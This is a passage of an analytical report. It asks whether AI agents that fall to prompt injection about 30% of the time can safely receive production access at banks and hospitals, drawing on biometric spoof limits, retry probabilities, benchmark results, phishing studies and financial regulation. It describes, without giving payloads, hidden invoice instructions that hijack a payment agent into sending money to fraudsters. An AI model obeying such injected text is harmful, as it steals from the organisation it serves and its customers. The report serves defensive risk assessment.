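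The two main schemes come from the Android Open Source Project, which sets rules that phone makers must meet, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, which certifies products through independent laboratories. The alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) also covers remote identity checks, in which software compares a selfie with the photo on an identity document.

| Scheme and tier | Highest share of spoofs that may succeed |
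|---|---|
| Android Class 1 | 30% |
| Android Class 2 | 20% |
| Android Class 3 | 7% |
| FIDO BioLevel 1 and 1+ | 15% for each type of spoof |
| FIDO BioLevel 2 and 2+ | 7% for each type of spoof |
| FIDO remote face check | 7% for each type, and under 4% overall |

Android ties each ceiling on attackers' success rate to what the sensor is allowed to do. A Class 1 sensor can unlock the phone, but apps can't use it. A Class 2 sensor can also confirm the user's identity to apps, and only a Class 3 sensor can release the cryptographic keys that apps protect with it. Android therefore already accepts a 30% success rate for attackers when the sensor has few permissions. Even with a Class 1 sensor, the phone must demand a PIN, password or stronger biometric after three failed attempts, and Android describes Class 1 as a temporary class that may disappear.

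When Google introduced the 7% threshold, Mohan (2018) explained in *Better Biometrics in Android P* that most fingerprint readers already scored about 7%, which made it a sensible starting point for other sensors. Weaker sensors could not authenticate payments. The choice of 7% had little to do with how much harm society can tolerate. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* later reported that some in the industry thought a strong sensor should score closer to 1%. The critics included companies that sell biometric security, but they have a point that a ceiling based on existing products doesn't show those products are safe enough.

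The test itself is more careful than many tests of agents. Android Open Source Project's *Measure biometric unlock security* describes two phases for face recognition:

1. In the calibration phase, testers look for the strongest attack. They cut eye holes in a printed photo, bend it at the cheeks and tilt it in steps of ten degrees until they find the position that unlocks the phone most reliably.
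2. In the test phase, they repeat that attack at least ten times on each of at least ten enrolled faces and divide the successes by all attempts.

The rate therefore describes the sensor's weakest known point for each type of spoof. With the recommended margin of error, a measured rate of 7% could mean a true rate from 2% to 12%. The protocol covers only known kinds of attack, and Android plans to revise it as new ones become practical.

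The way each scheme combines results matters as much as its ceiling. Android's 7% ceiling applies to all spoofs together. Any single type of spoof may succeed up to 40% of the time, although Android strongly recommends no more than 7%. FIDO applies its ceiling separately to each of 14 types. FIDO's approach is better for security, because a thief who knows that one type works 40% of the time will use it.

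A ceiling per attempt also says little without a limit on attempts. FIDO's remote face check allows at most five. If each try has a 7% chance and the tries are independent, an attacker who uses all five succeeds about 30% of the time:

$$1 - (1 - 0.07)^5 \approx 0.30$$

A spoof ceiling of 7% can therefore correspond to a 30% success rate per targeted person. With 20 tries, the most failures Android allows before a phone must ask for a PIN or password, the chance of a successful spoof would be about 77% if the tries were independent. They probably aren't, since the same mask tends to give the same result each time, but the attempt limit clearly provides much of the protection.

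### Random faults and attackers

Biometric testers also measure the false acceptance rate, which is the chance that a sensor accepts the finger or face of a random stranger who isn't trying to deceive it. Android requires this rate to be below 0.002%, or one in 50,000, but the same sensor can be in Class 3 if it accepts one fake in 14. The permitted rate is about 3,500 times higher for deliberate attempts to deceive the sensor, and FIDO Alliance warns that the false acceptance rate does not indicate how a sensor will perform against a dedicated attack.

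The difference arises because random faults occur independently of the moments when they would do most harm. A stuck valve doesn't make the reactor's pressure rise, so an engineer can get a realistic accident rate by multiplying how often the pressure rises by the fraction of time the valve is stuck. An attacker who learned that the valve was stuck would raise the pressure that same day. The valve would still be stuck only 0.5% of the time on average, but it would fail every time the attacker raised the pressure.

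According to *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025), the essence of security engineering is that somebody is actively trying to invalidate the assumptions on which a system depends, and of the many kinds of software bugs, only those that hackers use are a security concern. Fixing 99 of 100 equally serious weaknesses would prevent most random failures, but it might only delay an attacker until they found the last one.

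In the desktop tests of Claude Opus 5, every successful attack came from a single scenario, which shows how much an average rate can understate the risk from agents. If attacks succeeded at random at the average rate of 0.54%, an attacker making 50 attempts would have a 24% chance of succeeding at least once. Assuming independent attempts, an attacker who kept returning to the weak scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded, would have a 98% chance.

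Attackers also share what works, so when one fraudster finds wording that hijacks a popular agent, the risk quickly rises for every organisation using that agent. Server breakdowns are different, because a failure at one bank usually doesn't make a failure at another more likely. According to *A New Approach to Modeling and Analyzing Security of Networked Systems* (2016), existing mathematical models often assumed that the relevant random quantities were independent and that attacks arrived at random intervals, partly because attackers' ability to adapt is so hard to model.

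### Whether numerical limits carry over to agents

There is a reasonable case for giving agents a numerical limit. The EU has used fraud rates in regulation for years, although fraudsters adapt too, and biometric laboratories routinely certify products by how often attacks succeed. A number also gives vendors a target and makes it harder for them to describe a weak product as "secure".

In some areas of security, researchers can prove a limit on an attacker's chance of success. Ganesh, Banescu and Ochoa (2015), in *The Meaning of Attack-Resistant Systems*, consider a defence that scrambles a program's instructions with a secret random key. However skilled an attacker is, the code he injects turns into nonsense unless he guesses the key. For one common type of processor, they calculate that the first injected instruction has at most a one in 33 million chance of being valid.

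A language model has no such key. Ganesh and colleagues also state that it is practically impossible to show that a defence will resist a completely unknown attack method. This applies to prompt injection, so no test can set an upper limit on the success of attacks that nobody has written yet.

The safety bands apply least well to agents. Read as a probability of failure on demand, an attack success rate of 30% would miss even SIL 1, while 1.0% would just fall within it. Neither result would mean much, because the "demands" on an agent's defences are attacks, and the attacker decides how many there will be. According to IEC (2026), the standard's new edition sets no requirements for malicious action beyond hazard and risk analysis, and refers readers to separate security standards.

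*Cyber LOPA* (2020) tries to bridge this gap by adding the probability of a cyberattack to the calculation that sets a safety function's level. It acknowledges that such probabilities are debatable, because there is much less data on attacks than on physical failures. In its sensitivity analysis, when attack probabilities are small, an error of 0.001 changes the required risk reduction by around 15%, which usually leaves the level unchanged. Closer to the point where the design stops being acceptable, the same error changes the required risk reduction by about 80% or more. The method may help engineers compare designs, but the attack probability for an agent is not known to anywhere near that precision.

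Fraud rates carry over better, but only when there are many events and the losses are small enough that an organisation can wait for the figures. A bank could track the money lost through its payment agent each quarter and return to manual approval if the rate got too high. A hospital can't wait two quarters to find out how many patients received a wrong dose, and an army might never see enough incidents to calculate a rate.

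The spoof ceilings are the best precedent for an ASR limit, since they count attacks and get stricter as permissions grow. But they rely on physical obstacles that prompt injection doesn't face. A thief needs the phone and a copy of the owner's finger, while a fraudster can email the same hidden instruction to 10,000 companies at almost no cost. A phone can also detect a failed fingerprint and lock after a few tries. An agent that ignores a malicious instruction often doesn't record the attempt, so there is no count of failures to trigger a lockout, and the attacker can keep sending new versions. Applying the 7% ceiling to agents without the attempt limit would therefore protect their users much less than it protects phone owners.

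## Why a 30 percent residual rate fails

The figure of about 30% comes from developers' published tests, not a regulator's limit. Several quite different measurements are close to it, and some are much worse than others.

The best-documented case is Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Gray Swan tested it on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, using attacks that expert red teamers had refined in a public arena and that had worked on several models. The attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, summarises the first two rates as one in 20 and one in three. Opus 4.5 was still the most resistant model in the comparison, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* put competing models' rates as high as 92%.

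These numbers probably overstate the risk from indirect injection alone. Anthropic's system card has one chart for indirect injections and another that adds direct injections and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. The widely quoted numbers appear to come from the combined chart. Adding the direct attacks raised the rates for every model, so a fraudster who can only hide text in an invoice would have had a success rate below 33.6%. The benchmark also counts prohibited content and leaks of confidential information as successful attacks, not just unauthorised payments.

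The 33.6% is also only loosely a residual rate, which is measured with the stated defences in place. It mainly reflects the model's own training, because Anthropic describes its classifiers and special system prompts as additions for particular uses, such as browsing. A bank that connected the model to its payment system and added no defences would have roughly the same protection.

Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8 contain other figures close to 30%:

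| Model and test | Rate | What the rate counts | Safeguards around the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, coding | 29.9% | successful attempts | none |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | successful attempts | none |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 33.6% | success within 10 attempts | none described |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, browser | 30.2% | scenarios broken within 10 attempts | Anthropic's own |

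The two Sonnet models ran without extended thinking, and the two Opus models ran with it. Sonnet 4.6 is the clearest example of a residual rate near 30% because its safeguards were on. Its attempt rate in the same test was 12.5%, so an agent with a 30% attempt rate is considerably weaker than one with a 30% scenario rate.

Later models do far better, but Opus 5's 2.0% within 15 attempts isn't directly comparable with the 33.6%. It comes from a newer Gray Swan benchmark, which replaced the old one after Claude models nearly saturated it, according to TechFeed.

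A newer model isn't always harder to hijack. In Anthropic's desktop tests with thinking on, single attempts succeeded 0.46% of the time against Opus 4.7 and 7.14% of the time against its successor, Opus 4.8. A bank that automatically upgrades its agent's model could end up with a higher attack success rate than it approved.

### The argument against accepting it

The case against giving such an agent production access has four premises:

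1. Attackers can retry cheaply.
2. Repeated attempts make at least one success much more likely.
3. One success can cause serious or irreversible harm.
4. No other barrier reliably stops the harmful action.

If all of these premises are true, serious harm will eventually happen. A bank or hospital would then be approving a system that it expects to hurt the people it owes duties to. But some premises are weaker than others, and some depend on how the organisation sets up the agent.

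The assumption that retries are cheap is the easiest to defend, because a fraudster can send the same hidden instruction to many companies at almost no cost. If he targeted the agents of 1,000 companies and each attempt had a 30% chance of success, he could expect about 300 successes, even if every company blocked him after the first email.

Some set-ups do make retries difficult. If a bank accepts invoices only through a portal for registered suppliers, an attacker has to take over a supplier's account or pose as a new supplier, and may lose that access after one suspicious invoice. The attacker also learns less than one in an adaptive test, because someone outside the bank may see only whether the money arrives, not how the agent responded.

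Attackers who can retry may not do so. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Opus 4.5* that nothing stops repeated attempts, but that hardly anyone was trying very hard to write effective injections. He called the real defence at the time "security through obscurity". The invoice fraud campaign of October 2026, which used hidden instructions for agents, suggests that this protection is already weakening.

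### How retries add up

Suppose each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The attacker succeeds at least once in every other case:

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With *p* = 0.30 and ten attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Two attempts are enough for a better than even chance. At a rate of 2%, the attacker would need 35 attempts for that, and at 0.1% they would need 693.

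The results for Opus 4.5 and its rivals show how well the formula works on real models. The predictions below start from each model's success rate on one attempt:

| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts, predicted | Ten attempts, measured | 100 attempts, predicted | 100 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% | 99% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 53% | 41.9% | over 99% | 72.4% |
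| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 58% | 51.1% | over 99% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 74% | 60.7% | over 99% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 74% | 58.2% | over 99% | 87.8% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's success every time, and for the three Claude models the overestimate is larger at 100 attempts than at ten. This is probably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. The attacker breaks the easy ones within the first few attempts, and most later attempts fail against the hard ones.

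A simple model with two groups shows how this could work for Opus 4.5. It assumes that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of cases and no chance in the other 37%. The average success rate is then 4.7% for one attempt, 34.0% within ten attempts and 63.0% within 100, almost exactly as Gray Swan measured. Real cases surely don't divide so neatly, and three data points can't rule out other explanations, but variation between scenarios is enough to account for the gap.

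If each attempt on scenario *i* succeeds with probability *pᵢ*, the share of scenarios broken within *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ. This share is at least *p*, the average of the *pᵢ*, and at most 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. An average attempt success rate of 30% could therefore mean that anywhere from 30% to 97% of scenarios are broken within ten attempts. The share is 30% if three scenarios in ten are always broken and the rest never are, and 97% if all scenarios are equally weak.

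Opus 4.8 in the browser was in between. Single attempts succeeded 31.5% of the time, so the formula predicts that ten attempts would break 98% of scenarios, but Anthropic measured 62.8%. The gap can be much larger when the single-attempt rate is low. In the coding tests of Opus 4.5 without extended thinking, single attempts succeeded 0.7% of the time. The formula predicts 75% success within 200 attempts, but the adaptive attacker reached only 17.5%.

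This is good news for someone choosing a model for many different tasks, but less so for a bank with one payment agent. The agent does much the same task every day, so its risk is closer to that of a single scenario than to an average over many. If the bank's own tests show that 30% of hostile invoices succeed at that task, 97% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that at least one of ten varied attempts succeeds. The chance is lower if the emails are identical, because they would tend to give the same result each time, and it could be higher if the attacker learns from failed attempts.

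The 33.6% rate for Opus 4.5 already includes ten attempts, so using it as *p* in the formula counts the retries twice. Doing this for ten rounds of ten attempts would give 98%, but the measured rate for 100 attempts was 63%.

### Serious harm and other barriers

The agent's permissions mostly determine whether one successful injection causes serious harm. The same injection loses money if the agent can release payments, but only produces a bad draft if an employee has to approve them. The residual rate could be 30% in both cases, so it isn't enough on its own to judge the risk of serious harm.

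The claim that no other barrier reliably stops the action is the weakest part of the argument. In the browser tests of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's safeguards cut the share of broken scenarios from 62.8% to 3.9%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported Anthropic's view that Opus 5 is nearly immune in the company's own software. But Opus 5's rate of zero in the browser tests depends on safeguards that a bank building its own agent may not have.

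On the desktop, the same kind of protection did little against an attacker with 200 attempts. The share of Opus 4.8's desktop scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded was 50.0% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The safeguards probably didn't make things worse, because there were only 14 scenarios and the increase came from a single one, in which one attempt in 200 succeeded.

A true residual rate of 30% already includes the effect of filters, so any further reduction in risk has to come from something outside the test that measured it, such as a phone call to the supplier or a limit on what the agent can pay. Suppose a phone check catches 95% of fraudulent account changes, whatever wording the attacker used. Only 1.5% of hostile invoices would then lead to a loss, even though 30% still hijacked the agent. The calculation fails if the filters and the phone check share a weakness,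 for instance if the agent can also change the phone number the employee calls.

Willison recommends designing applications on the assumption that a motivated attacker will find a way to trick the model. On that assumption, a 30% residual rate is unacceptable for an agent that reads email from strangers and releases money with no independent check. The same rate might be acceptable for an agent that prepares a summary for someone who checks the original invoice.

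### Expected losses for the payment agent

A worked example shows the rate's financial effect. It assumes that five hostile invoices reach the bank's payment agent each month, that each successful attack costs the bank €40,000, and that nothing stops the payment afterwards. All three inputs are invented for illustration, and a real bank would find the attack frequency hardest to estimate.

$$\text{expected monthly loss} = \text{hostile invoices} \times \text{attack success rate} \times \text{loss per success}$$

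| Attack success rate per invoice | Expected monthly loss | Expected yearly loss | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one success in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | €60,000 | €720,000 | 18 | over 99.9% |
| 2% | €4,000 | €48,000 | 1.2 | 70% |
| 0.1% | €200 | €2,400 | 0.06 | 6% |

At a 30% residual rate, the bank has an 83% chance of losing money in the first month. It would pay fraudsters about once every three weeks, which is hard to defend to an examiner however much money the agent saves.

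The 2% row is less clear, because an expected loss of €48,000 a year could easily be less than the bank saves in wages. A company considering only its own finances might reasonably go ahead. But it would probably have at least one successful theft in the first year, and a regulated bank would have to explain why it went ahead despite expecting one.

The expected loss is proportional to the number of attacks, so a low residual rate doesn't protect a bank that becomes a popular target. At a 2% rate, 75 hostile invoices a month would cost as much as five do at 30%. At 0.1%, 1,500 would cost the same. Fraudsters who find an agent that pays out will probably send it more invoices, so the number may rise above five a month after the first success.

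Some losses could also be much larger than the €40,000 average. If one success in 50 redirected €2 million and the others still cost €40,000, the average loss per success would be about €79,000, and the expected losses in the table would roughly double. A bank could rule out the €2 million case only if it capped each payment.

For a hospital, the same arithmetic counts patients rather than money. If an agent that can change medication orders receives five hostile messages a month, a 30% rate means about 18 wrong orders a year, a 2% rate means about one a year, and a 0.1% rate means one roughly every 17 years. The hospital can't offset a wrong order against the time the agent saved elsewhere, so even the 2% rate looks hard to justify without another check.

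### People fail too

The best objection is that banks and hospitals already rely on people whom attackers can fool. If employees fall for 30% of well-written phishing emails and nobody considers removing their access, it seems unfair to reject an agent for failing at the same rate.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) has unusually good data on this. The study covered 19,789 full-time employees at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, over eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing in 2023. They included doctors, nurses, and finance, HR and IT staff. The hospital randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of training or to an untrained control group, and varied the order in which people received the emails. An employee failed by clicking the link in the email.

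| What the email was about | Share who clicked | Recipients, to the nearest hundred |
|---|---|---|
| A change to the vacation policy | 30.8% | 17,900 |
| A change to the dress code | 27.7% | 5,000 |
| A traffic or parking ticket | 18.6% | 17,700 |
| New building evacuation rules | 10.3% | 17,400 |
| A Docusign document | 9.6% | 23,500 |
| A medical document on OneDrive | 9.2% | 18,400 |
| A shared Microsoft document | 9.0% | 15,700 |
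| Open enrolment for benefits | 7.6% | 14,700 |
| A problem with a login account | 1.9% | 12,700 |
| A problem with an Outlook password | 1.8% | 4,900 |

The same staff looked very secure or very insecure depending on the email, much as a model's rate depends on the attack. In the first month 9.7% of them clicked, and by the end of the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. The average click rate, weighted by recipients, was about 12.7%. At that rate, the retry formula gives someone who received eight emails a 66% chance of clicking at least once. This is again higher than the observed figure, presumably because some people are more careful than others.

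Training helped very little. The average click rate in the training groups was 1.7 percentage points lower than in the control group. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Ho and colleagues also found no significant link between how recently someone had completed the annual security course and whether they clicked.

So the objection is serious. It is a little weaker because the tests count different things. A click on a link is usually only the start of an attack, while an agent fails a test by taking the harmful action itself. But people often go further than clicking. Caltech reported that more than 1,000 of its users entered their credentials on a fake site in a simulation, and that some departments had failure rates above 20%. The hospital had set its email system to let the simulated messages through, so its click rates, like many of the model rates, were measured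 without filters that would stop some real attacks.

Agents act faster than people. A deceived clerk might process a few dozen invoices in a day and mention something odd to a colleague, while a deceived agent could work through a month's backlog in minutes. This is a good reason to worry about an agent with no limits, but a weak reason to prefer people in general, because a bank can cap an agent's payments per hour or hold its transfers to new accounts.

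Copies of the same agent also share weaknesses in a way that employees don't. Even the vacation policy email failed with 69% of its recipients, any of whom could have warned the security team. If a bank runs 50 copies of one agent with the same instructions, an attack that works on one has a good chance of working on the others. The attacker may also be able to rehearse on his own copy of the model, which he can't do with a particular employee.

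The copies don't all fail together, though. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, many didn't work a second time, although attacks on the Claude and GPT families still succeeded in at least half of the reruns. Shared weaknesses can also help the defender, because a developer can fix every copy at once. Without safeguards, the browser attempt rate fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5, a far larger drop than any the hospital achieved by training its staff.

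The last difference is accountability. A clerk who knows the bank can question him about a suspicious payment, move him to other work or dismiss him has a reason to be careful. None of this works on an agent, so the people who approved and supervise it have to be responsible for what it does. The threat of discipline does more to deter dishonest employees than to protect honest ones from being tricked, because it doesn't help someone who never noticed anything wrong.

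None of these replies shows that an agent with a 30% rate is worse than a typical employee at the same task. To find out, a bank would have to give the same hostile invoices to its clerks and its agent, with the same checks after both. The hospital's results do support treating the agent like an employee who can be fooled. Well-run banks don't let one clerk both change an account number and release a large payment, and the agent shouldn't have that power either.

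### Benchmark rates and field rates

A vendor could also object that real attacks succeed less often than attacks in these tests. This is probably true at present. Gray Swan chose the attacks in its Agent Red Teaming benchmark because they worked on several models, so they are much stronger than a typical fraudster's first attempt. Dziemian and colleagues also warn against using the absolute rates from their competition to measure security in real deployments.

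Anthropic's browser rates also leave out injections that the model never viewed. In real use, a hostile email may go to a spam folder, or the injection may be in an attachment that the agent doesn't open. The success rate per email sent would then be lower than the rate per email read, even if the model were no better at resisting injections.

Tests can also understate the risk. In the desktop tests of Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, no attack succeeded within 200 attempts, and Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks. It also expected determined attackers with enough time to do better than its published results.

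If real attacks on the payment agent succeeded a tenth as often as those in the benchmark, the 30% rate would fall to 3%, and the expected loss would still be €72,000 a year on the assumptions above. With five hostile invoices a month, the bank would need a rate below about 0.17%, 180 times lower than the benchmark rate, to expect no more than one successful theft in ten years. The benchmark might overstate the success of careless attackers by that much, but a factor of 180 seems very optimistic for a skilled fraudster with his own copy of the model. A bank that wants to rely on it should first test its own agent with its own invoices.

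## What financial regulators require

US and EU financial rules set no maximum attack success rate for an AI agent. Regulators wrote most of these rules for employees who approve payments, models that produce estimates, and suppliers that run a bank's technology. The payment agent resembles all three because it makes decisions a clerk used to make and runs on a statistical model, which the bank usually rents from another company.

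### The gap in US model-risk guidance

On 17 April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators, namely the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. Model risk is the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or that staff misuse. The new guidance is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC.

The OCC bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A typical example is a credit model that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. The bank can check the model's reasoning and later compare its estimates with actual defaults. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

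The old methods also work poorly for agents. A payment agent takes actions as well as producing estimates. Comparing past results with predictions works only if future cases resemble past ones, and an attacker can prevent that by writing a new kind of invoice.

The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for ignoring it. The exclusion therefore reduced banks' certainty less than it might seem. The agencies also planned a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

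The OCC and the Federal Reserve have made AI a topic in every routine examination, according to a Reuters report cited in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026). Examiners asked banks what technical limits they place on a model, how people review its work, who can step in when it fails, and whether it has a kill switch. They also asked whether AI tools use data without authorisation, and how the bank would exit a contract with a supplier whose system an attacker had compromised. The agencies were gathering facts and did not prescribe particular practices.

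By October, US regulators were asking more specifically whether banks use Chinese-developed technology and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence*, a framework that tells its examiners what to consider when a bank uses AI. It has sixteen components, grouped under six pillars. The questions in the last column below are illustrations for the payment agent, not the OCC's wording.

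| Pillar | What examiners consider | A question about the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the agent may carry out | Can it change account numbers, or only read invoices? |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is wrong | How much could one bad payment cost? |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Must an employee approve a new account number? |
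| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it | Which executive answers for its payments? |
| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures | Can staff pay suppliers while the agent is off? |
| Assurance | What evidence there is that controls keep working | Has anyone outside the project team attacked it? |

The main principle is that controls could get stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify a use of AI by those consequences, how closely people oversee it, and the "transfer of agency", meaning how much of the decision the bank has handed over. Technical sophistication matters less. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts.

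Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists nine factors a bank could use for this classification. Three of them, data sensitivity, explainability and the provenance of the system, come out much the same whether the payment agent drafts payments or releases them. The other six do not:

| Factor | The agent drafts payments | The agent releases payments |
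|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a decision | An employee can catch a wrong account number | Money goes to the wrong account |
| Reversibility | Staff delete the draft | The bank has to ask another bank to return the money |
| Customer and financial impact | A loss only if the employee also misses the error | A loss up to the payment limit, each time |
| Autonomy | A person finishes the task | The agent finishes the task |
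| Permission scope | Read and draft | Read, change and release |
| Interdependencies | An approval queue | The payment system and supplier records |

Both versions could run on the same model and have the same attack success rate, but a bank that follows the OCC's reasoning would put them in different classes. The framework gives an example method for sorting uses into risk tiers. A bank can keep its own scale, but it would struggle to justify a low tier for an agent that releases payments to accounts it has changed itself.

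Three of the components apply directly to prompt injection. In the cybersecurity component, the OCC suggests treating the breadth of an agent's permissions and tools as part of its attack surface. Security engineers more often use "attack surface" for the places where an attacker can get in, and consider permissions when estimating the damage an attack could do. The practical advantage of the OCC's broader use is that an examiner can question a permission without knowing the agent's attack success rate. For example, an examiner can question the payment agent's permission to raise its own payment limit if it has never needed to.

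The monitoring component covers both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. Suppose the payment agent handles 10,000 invoices a month, five of them hostile, and 30% of the hostile ones succeed. The agent gets 99.985% of invoices right, but the bank loses €60,000 a month at €40,000 per theft. A bank has to look for hijackings specifically, because they barely affect the average.

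The framework distinguishes human approval before an action (human-in-the-loop) from active monitoring by someone with the authority and practical ability to intervene (human-on-the-loop). Many agents complete irreversible actions before anyone could react, so a supervisor who watches such an agent's payments on a screen lacks the practical ability to intervene, even with the authority to do so.

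### Guidance without an enforceable standard

The OCC's supervisory framework creates no enforceable standard. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that it sets no new expectations for banks, and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Under the framework, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks don't need a separate risk appetite for it. A bank can therefore count losses from its payment agent within the operational risk its board already accepts.

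The framework will probably have more influence than its legal status suggests. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that banks typically follow such guidance closely. The OCC also still expects banks to operate in a safe and sound manner and to obey the law, whatever technology they use. An examiner who thought the payment agent was dangerous would have to rely on those general duties and show how the agent breaches them.

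In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC made it harder for examiners to issue supervisory warnings, so that they focus on material financial risks instead of process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. The expected loss of €720,000 a year at a 30% attack success rate would be hard to call material at a bank that earns billions. An examiner might have to wait for a much larger theft, or find that the agent could cause one, before issuing a warning. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the regulators to scrap the new limits because of AI-related risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

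US regulators are also proposing to loosen their guidance on suppliers. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes a proposal of 11 September to replace a 2023 framework that the agencies call overly detailed. Banks would remain liable for what suppliers do when they perform regulated banking activities. Upgrading to a new model can make an agent easier to hijack, as Opus 4.8 did on the desktop. A bank that accepted such an upgrade automatically couldn't pass responsibility for the result to the developer.

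### The Treasury's control objectives

A bank that wants a more detailed checklist can use the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the US Treasury released on 19 February 2026 with a glossary of AI terms. The framework adapts NIST's general AI risk framework to finance. More than 100 financial institutions helped develop it, according to Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs*.

A bank first completes a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI. The answers place it at an adoption stage, and the stage determines which of 230 control objectives apply. This lets banks scale up their controls as they use more AI, according to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*. The objectives cover areas such as governance, data, validation, monitoring, suppliers and consumer protection. Many name a type of evidence and call for someone to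 own the control, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*.

Sorting controls by a bank's stage of AI adoption can understate the risk of a single system, a problem the OCC's approach avoids. A small bank with one AI system would seem to be at an early stage, but if that system can release payments, it could need stricter controls than a large bank's fifty drafting assistants. A bank would do better to classify each agent by the consequences of its actions, then use the Treasury's list to look for missing controls.

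The Treasury framework is also voluntary. ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) calls it "soft law" and predicts that it will still come up in examinations, internal audits and contract negotiations. Law firms earn money from helping banks comply, so they have some reason to stress the framework's importance. But the prediction about contracts is plausible, because a bank's purchasing team can copy a control objective into a contract, and the supplier then has to meet it. Parts of the framework quickly became outdated. According to KPMG, its references include the 2011 model-risk guidance, which regulators replaced two months after the Treasury released the framework.

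### DORA's binding duties

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is binding law and has applied to banks, payment companies, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It makes a firm's management body responsible for technology risk. It covers the systems a firm runs on, including AI agents with production access, though it has no special rules for agents.

What regulators require depends largely on whether the agent supports a "critical or important function", meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. An agent that releases customers' payments almost certainly does, while one that pays only the bank's own suppliers might not, even though a fraudster can steal money through either.

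Banks must test systems that support these functions at least once a year. Authorities also select larger or more important firms for threat-led penetration testing, usually at least every three years. It works roughly as follows:

1. The firm proposes which critical functions to test, and the authority approves the scope.
2. Threat intelligence specialists study who would attack this firm and how, and write scenarios.
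3. Testers attack the live production systems for at least twelve weeks. Only a small control team inside the firm knows about it.
4. The testers and the firm's defenders go through the attacks together, and the firm draws up a plan to fix what they found.

This kind of test is much closer to a real attack than any of the benchmarks. The testers can adapt their attacks to the bank's own agent, and they must get past the model, the phone call to the supplier and the payment limit. The result shows whether a determined attacker could take money.

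It doesn't produce a rate, however, and one test every three years is infrequent for systems whose developers replace the model every few months. The testers also have limited time and many other targets, so they may not test the agent unless the threat scenarios mention it. A bank would need to add its own prompt injection tests whenever the model changes.

DORA requires a firm to send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of that notice, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

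A single hijacked payment may not count as a major incident. To be classified as major, an incident must affect critical services and either involve malicious, unauthorised access that could lead to data loss or exceed at least two of several thresholds. One threshold is €100,000 in costs and losses, which a €40,000 theft doesn't reach. However, incidents with the same apparent root cause count together if they happen at least twice within six months. At a 30% success rate, attacks on the payment agent in the earlier example would result in about nine thefts in that time, worth €360,000.

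It is less clear whether a prompt injection counts as unauthorised access, because the attacker never logs in and the agent uses its own valid credentials to do something its permissions allow. A cautious bank would report the thefts, but one that wanted to avoid reporting could argue that no unauthorised access had occurred. It might also fail to notice the first few thefts.

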